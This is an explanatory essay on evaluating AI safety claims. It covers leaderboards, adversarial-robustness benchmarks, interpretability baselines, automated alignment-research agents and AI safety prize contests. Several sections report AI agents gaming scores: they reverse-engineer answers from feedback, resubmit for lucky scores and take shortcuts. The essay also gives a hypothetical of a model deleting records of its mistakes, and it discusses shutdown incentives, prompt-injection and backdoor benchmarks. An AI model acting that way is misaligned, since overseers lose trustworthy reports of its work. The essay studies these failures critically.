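Choosing the margin in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets it automatically, at about one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the old best. When they used it to re-score 1,785 entries from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions, the ranking hardly changed. That contest had little overfitting, so the trial mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm in such cases.

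The Ladder gives teams no credit for real improvements smaller than the margin, and small improvements accounted for most of the progress in speech recognition. It also assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The Ladder also does not remove the luck in the best of 27 attempts, because a score two standard errors too high can clear a margin of one standard error. Correcting for that luck requires a fresh test of the chosen model.

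### Do safety rankings start a race to the top?

Rankings might be worth their faults if they made companies compete to be safer. Duan argues for such competition in *Race to the Top*. AI researchers already compete for the top score on benchmarks their colleagues respect, so in Duan's view respected safety benchmarks could draw them into safety work, including in countries where other kinds of influence are weak. The Future of Life Institute hopes its Index will put "reputational pressure" on companies, and Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes his company's tracker will start a race to the top.

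The evidence so far is weak and mixed. IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety* reports that Anthropic got a C in the first Index, in 2024, and the other five companies got D+ or lower. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since risen to C, and Anthropic to C+. But of the eight companies the institute graded in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, four fell, three stayed the same and only Meta rose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development, so ranking near the top did not prevent a retreat.

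The Index may not have caused Meta's rise either. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework, but several companies were doing the same as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States.

Average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on how much they disclose about their models, have also been uneven. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) gives the average as 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The rise would be expected if public scores encouraged disclosure, but it did not last. Part of the fall may be due to the 2025 edition's new criteria and new companies, including xAI, which scored only 14.

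Competition can also reward the wrong thing. A ranking based only on refusals would encourage developers to build chatbots that refuse too much, and one whose scores rise with capability would encourage safetywashing. Duan expects even a poor benchmark to do some good, because people can criticise it openly and because competition brings money and staff into safety work. That view is reasonable if everyone treats the ranking as provisional, but much less reassuring if customers or regulators take first place as proof that a model is safe.

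Rankings seem most likely to help with narrow failures that developers can fix and outsiders can measure. On Gray Swan's test of cheating, rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the worst performers have room to improve. To test whether publicity makes developers improve, Gray Swan could measure two sets of similar failures, publish the results for only one set, and check a year later whether developers had improved more on that set.

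## When a safety result counts as general

A result is general if it holds beyond the models, tasks and conditions that researchers tested. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate of 0.8%, for example, describes only one model on one test. A researcher who claims to have found a way to stop models cheating is making a general claim, because the method should also work on other models and tasks.

### Seven criteria

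No single experiment can show that a result is general, but researchers can rule out the most common reasons why it might not be:

| Criterion | What it rules out |
| --- | --- |
| A claim precise enough to fail | A claim that would fit any result |
| Success on held-out tasks | A method that fits only the tasks its inventors practised on |
| Success on other model families and sizes | A quirk of one model |
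| A comparison with strong, simple baselines | Credit for a gain that a cheaper method would also produce |
| Tests by people who know the method and try to break it | Safety that lasts only until attackers learn how the method works |
| Independent replication | Mistakes, luck and selective reporting by the original team |
| Survival in production training | A gain that disappears in a large commercial model or after further training |

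"Our method makes models more honest" is too vague to refute, because if a test goes badly, the inventors can say it measured the wrong kind of honesty. They could instead claim that the method at least halves how often any chat model with 2 to 70 billion parameters knowingly states a falsehood under pressure. Finding one such model whose rate barely fell would refute that claim.

Model size matters because larger models don't always behave like better versions of small ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize, for example, collected tasks on which larger models did worse. Testing five sizes from one family is weaker evidence that a result is general than testing five families, since models in a family usually share much of their training data and methods.

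A result can miss some of these criteria and still deserve credit, as long as the evidence supports the full claim. A safeguard that works only on one company's models is still valuable to that company.

### Defences of image classifiers

The history of adversarial examples shows what can happen when researchers test only their own defences. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that someone has altered slightly to make a program misclassify it. A person may not notice the change.

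In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference that year. All nine were claimed to work even against an attacker with full knowledge of the model and the defence. They left out two other defences with mathematical proofs of security and one with a weaker claim.

Seven of the nine defences disrupted the signal that standard attacks use to search for a harmful change, so those attacks missed harmful changes that still existed. When Athalye and colleagues adjusted the attacks to account for this, six defences failed completely, with accuracy under attack of 0% to 9%. The seventh failed partially, keeping 55% accuracy on the easier task of reading handwritten digits.

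The two defences without the flaw both used adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. One kept 47% accuracy under attack. The other kept 15%, even though its attacker could change inputs only about half as much.

These results were decisive because each original paper had specified exactly how much an attacker could alter an image, and Athalye and colleagues stayed within those limits. They also point out that attackers have the easier job, because one successful attack refutes a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

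Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of the flaw and said that the list might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that other researchers still began using the list as a sufficient test. A defence could therefore show none of the five signs and still have the flaw. A checklist is useful for rejecting bad defences, but it can't replace an attempt to break the defence being evaluated.

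### RobustBench

By late 2020 there were more than 2,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences worked. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard to find out. It ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of images a model classifies correctly no matter which allowed change an attacker makes.

Nobody can calculate robust accuracy exactly for a large model, so testers attack the model and count the images it still gets right. A better attack might fool it on more of them, which means the count can overstate robust accuracy but not understate it. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look better than it is.

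RobustBench deals with the problem in several ways:

1. Its organisers run the same four attacks on every model, independently of the people who submitted it.
2. They exclude three kinds of defence that often make standard attacks harder without making the model much more robust.
3. They flag results that look unreliable and invite outsiders to design attacks for particular models.
4. If an outsider's attack gets a lower accuracy than the standard ones, they publish that figure too.

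The exclusions make the scores more trustworthy, but an excellent defence of an excluded kind would get no credit. Croce and colleagues say they will lift the restrictions if someone finds a reliable standard test for those defences.

An early copy of RobustBench's leaderboard, from late 2020, lists four defences that scored 1.35% or less, compared with 0% for an undefended model. Leading conferences had accepted papers on two of them. The adversarially trained model that kept 47% in the 2018 re-test scored 44% on RobustBench, so that result held up when a second team tested it with new attacks.

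Later models have done better. These scores are for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, when an attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255:

| Model | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Adversarial training, from a 2018 paper | 44.0% |
| Best model in late 2020 | 65.9% |
| Best model before the 2024 study below | 71.1% |
| Best model in that study | 74% |
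| Best model in a July 2026 review | 75.3% |

Some of this improvement came from bigger models and more data rather than better defences. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% partly by training on 300 million synthetic images. They predict that this score would level off near 90% with further scaling. Matching human performance that way would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips then available.

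They estimate that people also score only about 90%, because the attacks change about a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fits. The estimate comes from a small study, but it suggests that the realistic maximum is well below 100%. By that estimate, the best model has reached about five-sixths of human performance.

A robust model is also usually less accurate on ordinary images, and papers rarely report how much less. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's models with ordinary models, which had no adversarial training. The 98 models on the CIFAR-10 list above, published between 2018 and 2024, were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The most robust of them gets 93.6% of ordinary images right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Someone who doesn't expect attacks may reasonably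 prefer the ordinary model.

Researchers also disagree about whether the standard test represents a realistic danger. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the test permits changes so large that even simple detection software spots nearly all of the altered images. It also found that the attacks became less effective as image resolution increased.

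People have spent years trying to break adversarial training, so it supports a fairly general claim about attackers. But that claim covers only one kind of small change to the input. Athalye and colleagues noted that training against this kind of change gives only limited protection against others, and Croce and colleagues call resistance to it "necessary but not sufficient" for robustness.

### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

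Researchers who study the inside of AI models have had a similar argument about baselines. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, chosen from thousands or millions. Its users hope that each feature will match a concept people recognise, such as deception. Many early results were features that seemed to make sense, but finding such features did not show that the method was better than simpler ones.

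The obvious simple alternative is a linear probe. To build one, researchers collect examples with and without some property, record the model's internal activity on each, and fit a weighted sum of that activity that separates the two groups.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder features with probes and other simple classifiers trained on the model's raw activations. The comparison covered 113 datasets and focused on difficult conditions: few examples, very uneven class sizes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Autoencoders should have had an advantage in these conditions, because a small set of meaningful features ought to make it harder to learn the wrong pattern.

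The autoencoder probes beat the simple methods on some datasets, but two equally good methods would each win about half the time, so a list of wins proves little. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding autoencoders to the simple methods, and picking whichever method did best on validation data, improved results. They found no consistent gain. They also found that simple methods could reveal mislabelled data about as well as autoencoders, which had seemed good at it.

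Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe did this almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of request, where probes based on sparse autoencoders did worse. The team then deprioritized research on sparse autoencoders.

In one of the two main replies, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept the negative results but say they concern the wrong use of sparse autoencoders. If researchers already have labelled examples of harmful intent, a probe trained on those labels has an obvious advantage over an autoencoder. But an autoencoder needs no labels, so it may reveal something that nobody thought to look for.

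Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, address a different use of autoencoders, changing a model's behaviour by strengthening a feature. An earlier comparison, AxBench, had found that autoencoders were much worse at this than prompting. Arad and colleagues got results two to three times as good by choosing features for their effect on the model's output rather than the text that activates them.

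Both replies are reasonable, and both narrow the original claim. A claim about discovery also needs its own simple baseline, such as asking a language model to read the same texts and suggest patterns. Without the comparison with probes, people might have kept crediting autoencoders for detection that probes could do with much less compute.

### Performance gap recovered

AI systems can now do some of this research themselves if a computer can score the results. For example, they have worked on how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is weaker. This is a proxy for the problem people may later face of supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

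The usual score is performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the weak teacher's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from that teacher, and "ceiling" is the same model's accuracy when it learns from correct answers instead. If weak is 60%, student is 72% and ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. A student that only equals its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative score.

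Performance gap recovered (PGR) is unreliable when the teacher is nearly as good as the ceiling. If the gap between them is 20 points, a one-point error in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05, but if the gap is 4 points, the same error changes it by 0.25. Readers should therefore look at the teacher, student and ceiling accuracies as well as the ratio.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which ran their own experiments and shared their findings. The strong model had about 4 billion parameters and the weak one about half a billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

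Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the people. If they worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the task, or a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning known methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and had the people's code to start from. The result is good evidence that agents can search cheaply for solutions to this kind of problem, but much weaker evidence that an agent does better research than a person in the same number of hours.

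The agents could also submit unlimited entries and see the score each time, so the test data became practice data, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others worked out correct answers from changes in the score. On a mathematics task, one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to pick the most common answer, which was usually right. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

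### From chat to mathematics, code and production

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to new kinds of task, allowing changes to the settings but not the methods. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline. The second-best had 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. That method depended on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

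A held-out test is useful only if it removes any shortcut the method might be using. The researchers had set aside harder mathematics and coding problems for testing, but some of the agents' shortcuts worked on those too, because both sets contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend trying such methods on entirely new datasets.

They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the score by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues call it only one of the best and report a PGR of 0.78 for it, well below the record of 0.97. The best method may therefore never have been tested on the production systems.

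The researchers suspect they failed to get a useful signal out of the larger model, since they tried only one simple way of asking for its preferences. That is plausible, but the production claim still has no support. The evidence so far is that one of these methods carries over to some new tasks on small models.

### Ten alignment failures

A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had agents try to fix ten failures closer to those that developers deal with, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking, privacy violations and obeying jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small open model and tested them for up to 48 hours.

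The version on Anthropic's blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the evidence more accurately, since all ten failures already had public benchmarks.

For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

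This measure resembles PGR, except that a perfect score may be out of reach. It combines three to five benchmarks for each failure using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another averages 50%, but its geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%. A method that closes none of the gap on even one benchmark scores zero overall.

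Chen and colleagues built in several other checks:

1. The agents never saw the test questions, and did not know that there was a held-out benchmark for each failure.
2. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores for general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.
3. Another AI model read each method's code before it ran and blocked any that copied answers from a stronger model.
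4. Each agent had to describe its method in writing before it saw the result, so that it could not invent a better rationale afterwards.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced misbehaviour in nearly all comparisons using Petri, an open-source tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke it.

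When agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. This is a reason to use varied benchmarks in such projects, and another reason to distrust a safety claim that rests on a single test.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team then trained the target model with each idea three times.

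The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general capability.

Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison because the people could not improve their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents saw the score of every attempt and tried again. Revising ideas in this way is a large part of research. A person whose first idea lowered the model's mathematics score slightly too far might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

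The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all 150 methods had been equally good, luck would typically have put the highest score about 2.6 standard errors above the true value. The methods were not equally good, so the bias is probably smaller. The held-out benchmark helps check for this bias, because luck on the practice benchmarks shouldn't carry over to another one.

Averages can also exaggerate the difference. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the human figure averages six people's proposals, while the agents' figure uses the best method from each run. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead.

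Chen and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so using agents this way could be worthwhile even if the researchers would have done better in a fairer comparison. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

### What remains untested

The study also included a trial closer to production. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

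This is a better result than the attempt with Sonnet 4, but the agent had been optimising the audit score, so the audit was no longer an independent test. The released model's training also had to deal with many problems outside the ten. The researchers did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before relying on the method.

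Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from these 39 attempts. But the model that checked for cheating was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that the agents also failed to recognise as cheating.

The paper shares two authors with Wen and colleagues' study, and both projects involved Anthropic, so they don't count as independent replications of each other. Both teams have published their code, so outside researchers can try to repeat the results on models and benchmarks they choose. Successful replications still wouldn't show whether the results hold for the hard-to-supervise tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because those tasks have no score for an agent to improve.

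### Theorems

A theorem doesn't need a held-out test, since a correct proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. Applying it to real AI systems requires checking that they meet those assumptions.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that a strong model can learn a task from a weaker one while keeping its knowledge of other tasks. The proof is for a simplified network, and the guarantee depends partly on how good the weak model is and how closely the training examples concentrate on the task. Applying the theorem to a commercial chatbot would require evidence that the chatbot learns similarly enough to that network.

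Researchers can also study what happens when an assumption fails. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) assumes that a strong model's earlier training has already given it some grasp of the task. In simulations where that grasp was very poor, the strong model failed to generalise, even with an informative teacher. The agents' second-best method may have failed on code for a similar reason, since it relied on guesses that the strong model was bad at making.

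Simulations show that an assumption matters, but they can't show that real systems satisfy it. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) goes further by deriving an upper limit on a strong model's errors and measuring the quantities in the formula for four practical training methods. The results suggest that variance in the strong model could give early warning that the model is becoming confidently wrong where its teacher is weak.

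An upper limit can also be correct but give a developer little help, as when a theorem guarantees an error rate below 60% and the actual rate is 5%. A theorem about safety deserves more credit when its assumptions can be checked and its limit is close to what happens in practice.

### Conceptual arguments

Researchers can judge a conceptual argument partly by the work it made possible. For example, comparing people supervising a smarter AI to a weak model teaching a strong one turned a problem that nobody could yet study directly into an experiment with a score. Wen and colleagues could then give that experiment to AI agents.

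An argument can also help people choose what to work on. Bowkis and colleagues published their warning about hard-to-supervise research in May 2026. By August, Chen and colleagues had cited it as a reason to start with failures that existing benchmarks could measure.

Counting citations is a poor way to measure this kind of influence, because people often cite a paper in passing. A better test is whether later researchers would have done something different without the argument, and whether they learned anything from it.

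Useful arguments can still be wrong. The theory of the luminiferous aether led physicists to run an important experiment that helped refute it. Such an argument deserves credit for making a question testable, but its influence is not evidence that its conclusion is true.

### Demonstrations of failure

A single demonstration can refute a claim that something never happens, as the attacks on image defences did. It doesn't show how often the failure happens in ordinary use. To judge that, readers need to know how contrived the setting was, including whether the researchers told the model to misbehave, left it no acceptable way to finish the task, or searched through thousands of prompts to find one that worked.

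Researchers can test whether a safety result is general by removing the artificial parts of the experiment one at a time. Suppose a model deletes a record of its mistakes in 40% of runs when its instructions say to succeed at any cost, and in 15% when they don't. The instruction accounts for more than half of the deletions in the first case, but the model still deletes records without it. If the rate then falls to 1% when the record contains no mistakes, the model probably deletes records to hide its mistakes.

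The cheating in Wen and colleagues' study is a fairly natural demonstration, because nobody asked the agents to cheat and none of the researchers predicted the methods they used. Unlimited submissions made the problem worse, but when the researchers limited them, the same kinds of cheating appeared at every practical limit. It stopped only when the agents had about ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work. Other researchers who let agents optimise an automatic score should expect similar behaviour.

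## Prizes announced in advance

By 2017 nobody had written a goal for alignment research clear enough for an XPrize. A sponsor without such a goal can still hold a judged contest, in which a panel decides who deserves the money. Most AI safety contests have relied at least partly on a panel, although a few had a criterion that anyone could check.

### Falling entries in the AI Alignment Prize

The AI Alignment Prize opened in November 2017 with $5,000 in prize money. *Announcement*, by the organisers Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, reports more than 40 entries in two months, far more than they had hoped for. They raised the total to $15,000 for six winners.

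Interest then fell. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) received work from only 12 people in the third round and gave two of them a total of $10,000. They thought two and a half months might be too short, so they kept the fourth round open for five and a half. It drew 10 entries, and they awarded four prizes worth $20,000 in total before closing the contest.

The average payout per entry was at most $15,000 ÷ 40, or $375, in the first round and $20,000 ÷ 10, or $2,000, in the fourth. Most of this increase came from the fall in entries, since total spending rose by only a third. Entrants didn't know the total in advance, because the organisers had promised only $5,000 in the first round and at least $10,000 in the fourth. The number of participants may have fallen less than the number of entries, because the fourth round was the first to limit them to one entry each.

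One organiser thought the prize offered too little money and prestige. On this view, nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and each fall in entries made winning less prestigious, which put off more people. A reader replied that fewer entries also improve everyone's chances, so the number of entries should level off above zero. The chances did improve, from at most 15% of entries winning in the first round to 40% in the fourth. Others suggested that the novelty had worn off, or that newcomers gave up when they saw how polished the winning work was.

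A more damaging explanation was that the prize mostly paid for work that people would have done anyway. One reader noted that no winner seemed to have a full-time project outside alignment, though Alexander Turner, who won second prize in the third round, had been studying and doing research on molecule design, and had developed the winning idea in spare time over several months. Vanessa Kosoy, who won first prize in that round, said that without the contest she would probably have written her essay much later or not at all. The essay explained a research programme she was already working on, so the prize seems to have paid for a clear explanation more than for new research.

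The organiser concluded that beginners need steady support more than a small chance of a large reward. Another reader thought a year was too short a trial, because people will plan six months of work around a prize only if they trust it will still exist. Four rounds are too few to settle the question, but a survey of people who had stopped entering would have been an easy way to find out more.

### Answering proposals with counterexamples

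Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, which ran a contest with tighter rules in early 2022. The contest was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the cameras will show, and a component called the reporter answers questions about what is really happening. People can reward the reporter only for answers that look right to them.

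Two reporters could both get perfect scores in training and still give different answers when a thief takes the diamond and puts a fake picture in front of the camera. An honest reporter will answer that the diamond is gone, while one that has learned to give the answer a person watching the video would believe will answer that it is still there.

Entrants proposed training methods that would favour the honest reporter, and the judges looked for a situation where each proposed method would fail. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a method earned at least $5,000 if it handled every counterexample already published, so that the judges had to invent another. A method the judges hadn't considered could earn $50,000 if it looked promising enough or if they needed a new idea to break it.

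One family of proposals shows how this worked:

1. Some entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers differ between situations that look the same on camera. The judges replied that a dishonest reporter could invent varied answers at random. They had already published this counterexample, so the best of these proposals got a $1,000 honourable mention.
2. Others suggested rewarding answers that help a second AI with some task. The judges replied that a reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words. They considered this an easy trick, and again gave only honourable mentions.
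3. Some entrants blocked the trick by restricting the wording of answers and requiring them to be consistent. To break these proposals, the judges had to imagine a reporter that hides information in claims people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. They considered this a substantial new assumption and awarded prizes.

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, but no proposal won $50,000. Its *ELK prize results* reports that most entries explored approaches the center's researchers had already considered. It also explains why each main family of proposals fails, which is more useful to later researchers than a list of winners.

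The rules still left a lot to judgement. Two counterexamples can have the same structure but different details, and the judges had to decide whether the second counted as new. They admit that their standards shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest. They also warn that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

### Who should judge?

In late 2022 AI Alignment Awards, a new contest funded by Open Philanthropy, asked for 500-word essays on two problems and offered up to $100,000. One problem was goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. The other was how to build a capable system that lets people shut it down. The organisers mainly wanted to find people who had never worked on alignment but might be good at it.

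AI Alignment Awards received 118 submissions and gave seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. The largest was less than a sixth of the advertised maximum, although the organisers had said from the start that most prizes would be between $1,000 and $20,000.

The judges sometimes rewarded understanding more than the proposal itself. John Wentworth wrote that one $11,000 winner's proposal "isn't particularly promising" but showed an unusually strong grasp of part of the problem. Rewarding understanding makes sense if the aim is to find researchers, but it makes an award weak evidence of progress on the problem.

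Other winners produced results that anyone can check. Elliott Thornley won the $16,000 prize partly for two theorems about why useful agents tend to try to cause or prevent their own shutdown. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that a system can't always follow both of these reasonable-sounding rules:

1. If two actions are equally likely to lead to shutdown, prefer the one with the higher expected score.
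2. If one action scores higher than another when shutdown happens, and also when it doesn't, prefer that action, even if the two differ in how likely shutdown is.

An invented example with four actions shows the conflict:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
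| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The first rule makes the system prefer A to B and C to D, and the second makes it prefer B to C and D to A, so it always prefers some other action to the one it chooses. Nate Soares, one of the judges, expected the proof to be useful for analysing other proposals, because each must give up one of the two rules.

The judging panel for the AI Alignment Awards contest drew criticism as soon as the contest opened. In a reply to the announcement, a reader called Jan counted only one first-author paper by the four judges at top machine-learning conferences. Sam Bowman, who was helping with another contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, thought the judging would probably be fair. But he expected the combination of large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small, insular community to look "pretty fishy" to established researchers and damage the field's reputation with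 them.

The organisers replied that they had chosen people who had thought hard about these two problems, and that established researchers were not their main audience. They agreed that quantitative criteria and a diverse panel would be better, other things being equal, but they thought many core problems in alignment were not yet defined well enough for quantitative grading.

That is a good defence of the criteria, since no automatic score could have assessed Thornley's essay, but a weaker one of the panel, because experts from outside the alignment community can also judge a proof or an argument. Another critic, who had worked on the shutdown problem for years and considered its technical side mostly solved, thought that two of the judges believed only a scientific revolution could solve alignment, and wondered what would happen to less radical proposals. When experts disagree about whether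 a problem is still open, the choice of judges can decide who wins.

The published results do not show how many established researchers chose not to enter. At least one experienced researcher, Ethan Perez, did enter. He and three colleagues won $6,000 for using language models to write tests of language models. The organisers divided the money among the three colleagues because Perez had advised the contest. The team had already generated 154 datasets, which they are unlikely to have done for a share of $6,000.

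### Tasks on which larger models do worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize relied more on measurement. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe asking the public for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. In one winning task, models were instructed to write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to ignore the instruction and finish with "fonder".

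Each entrant submitted at least 300 test items and results from several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that no task could win just because of a quirk in GPT-3. They also paid people to check a sample of each winning task's answers. Otherwise an entrant could have submitted easy questions with the wrong answers marked as correct, and larger models would have appeared to do worse because they got more questions right.

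The prize still needed judges to assess the importance and novelty of each task as well as the strength of the trend. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists these among the criteria. The organisers had $250,000 available for a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 each and ten third prizes of $5,000 each. They received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes, for a total of $55,000. They gave no grand or second prizes because, although many tasks had a clear trend, none had shown convincingly enough that the failure would matter in real use.

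Wei and colleagues then tried the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose again, and on one it rose throughout. When they added a single worked example to the prompt, the four downward trends also reversed or flattened.

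Wei and colleagues suggest that many of the tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model. Suppose a model must choose which of two things a beagle is not. A small model picks at random. A medium-sized model can identify a beagle as a dog but doesn't account for the "not", so it picks "dog" with high confidence. A larger model accounts for the "not" and answers correctly.

Some tasks remained unsolved even though their trends reversed. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six tasks whose trends reversed, the largest PaLM model still did worse than a small one. OpenAI's GPT-4 did well on one of the four tasks that remained difficult for PaLM, but did worse than chance on the "heavy" task, which Wei and colleagues had counted as reversing.

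The criterion also had a weakness that nobody could find by checking the answers. In one winning task, about a rule of logic, the correct answer to every question was "Yes". Models usually scored close to either 100% or 0%, and McKenzie and colleagues think this was probably because a model that leaned towards "No" would get everything wrong. The trend was real, but it was weaker evidence about the models' grasp of logic than it appeared to be.

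The winners earned their prizes by finding what the contest asked for, trends that held across most of the model families tested. Testing on private models had protected the organisers against the quirks of one family, but it could not show how larger models would perform. The reversals were a useful finding because they showed that a trend in small models may not continue in large ones. Improvements can reverse too. On a task that tested whether models would ignore instructions planted in a text, performance improved with size at first and then got worse.

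### SafeBench

In March 2024, the Center for AI Safety opened SafeBench, a contest that offered prizes for new benchmarks and gave entrants eleven months. The rules excluded any benchmark released before the contest began. They also required each benchmark to separate safety clearly from capability, to avoid encouraging general advances in capability.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the judges assessed nearly 100 submissions on how clearly they measured safety, how beneficial progress on them would be, and how easy the measurements were to evaluate. The judges were Zico Kolter, Mark Greaves, Bo Li and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, provided the $250,000 in prizes.

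| Winner | Prize | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench | $50,000 | Solving 40 professional-level hacking exercises |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Resisting instructions hidden in material an agent reads |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Attacks that plant hidden triggers in a model |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Exploiting 40 critical flaws in web applications |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Resisting jailbreaks that use text and images |
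| Poser | $20,000 | Detecting models that misbehave when unlikely to be caught |
| SAD | $20,000 | A model's knowledge of itself and its situation |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Correcting mistakes in biology lab protocols |

Cybench, CVE-Bench, SAD and BioLP-bench measure abilities that could make a model more dangerous. They are useful for deciding how much caution a model needs. But a rising score is a reason for more caution, so they can't show that anyone has made a model safer.

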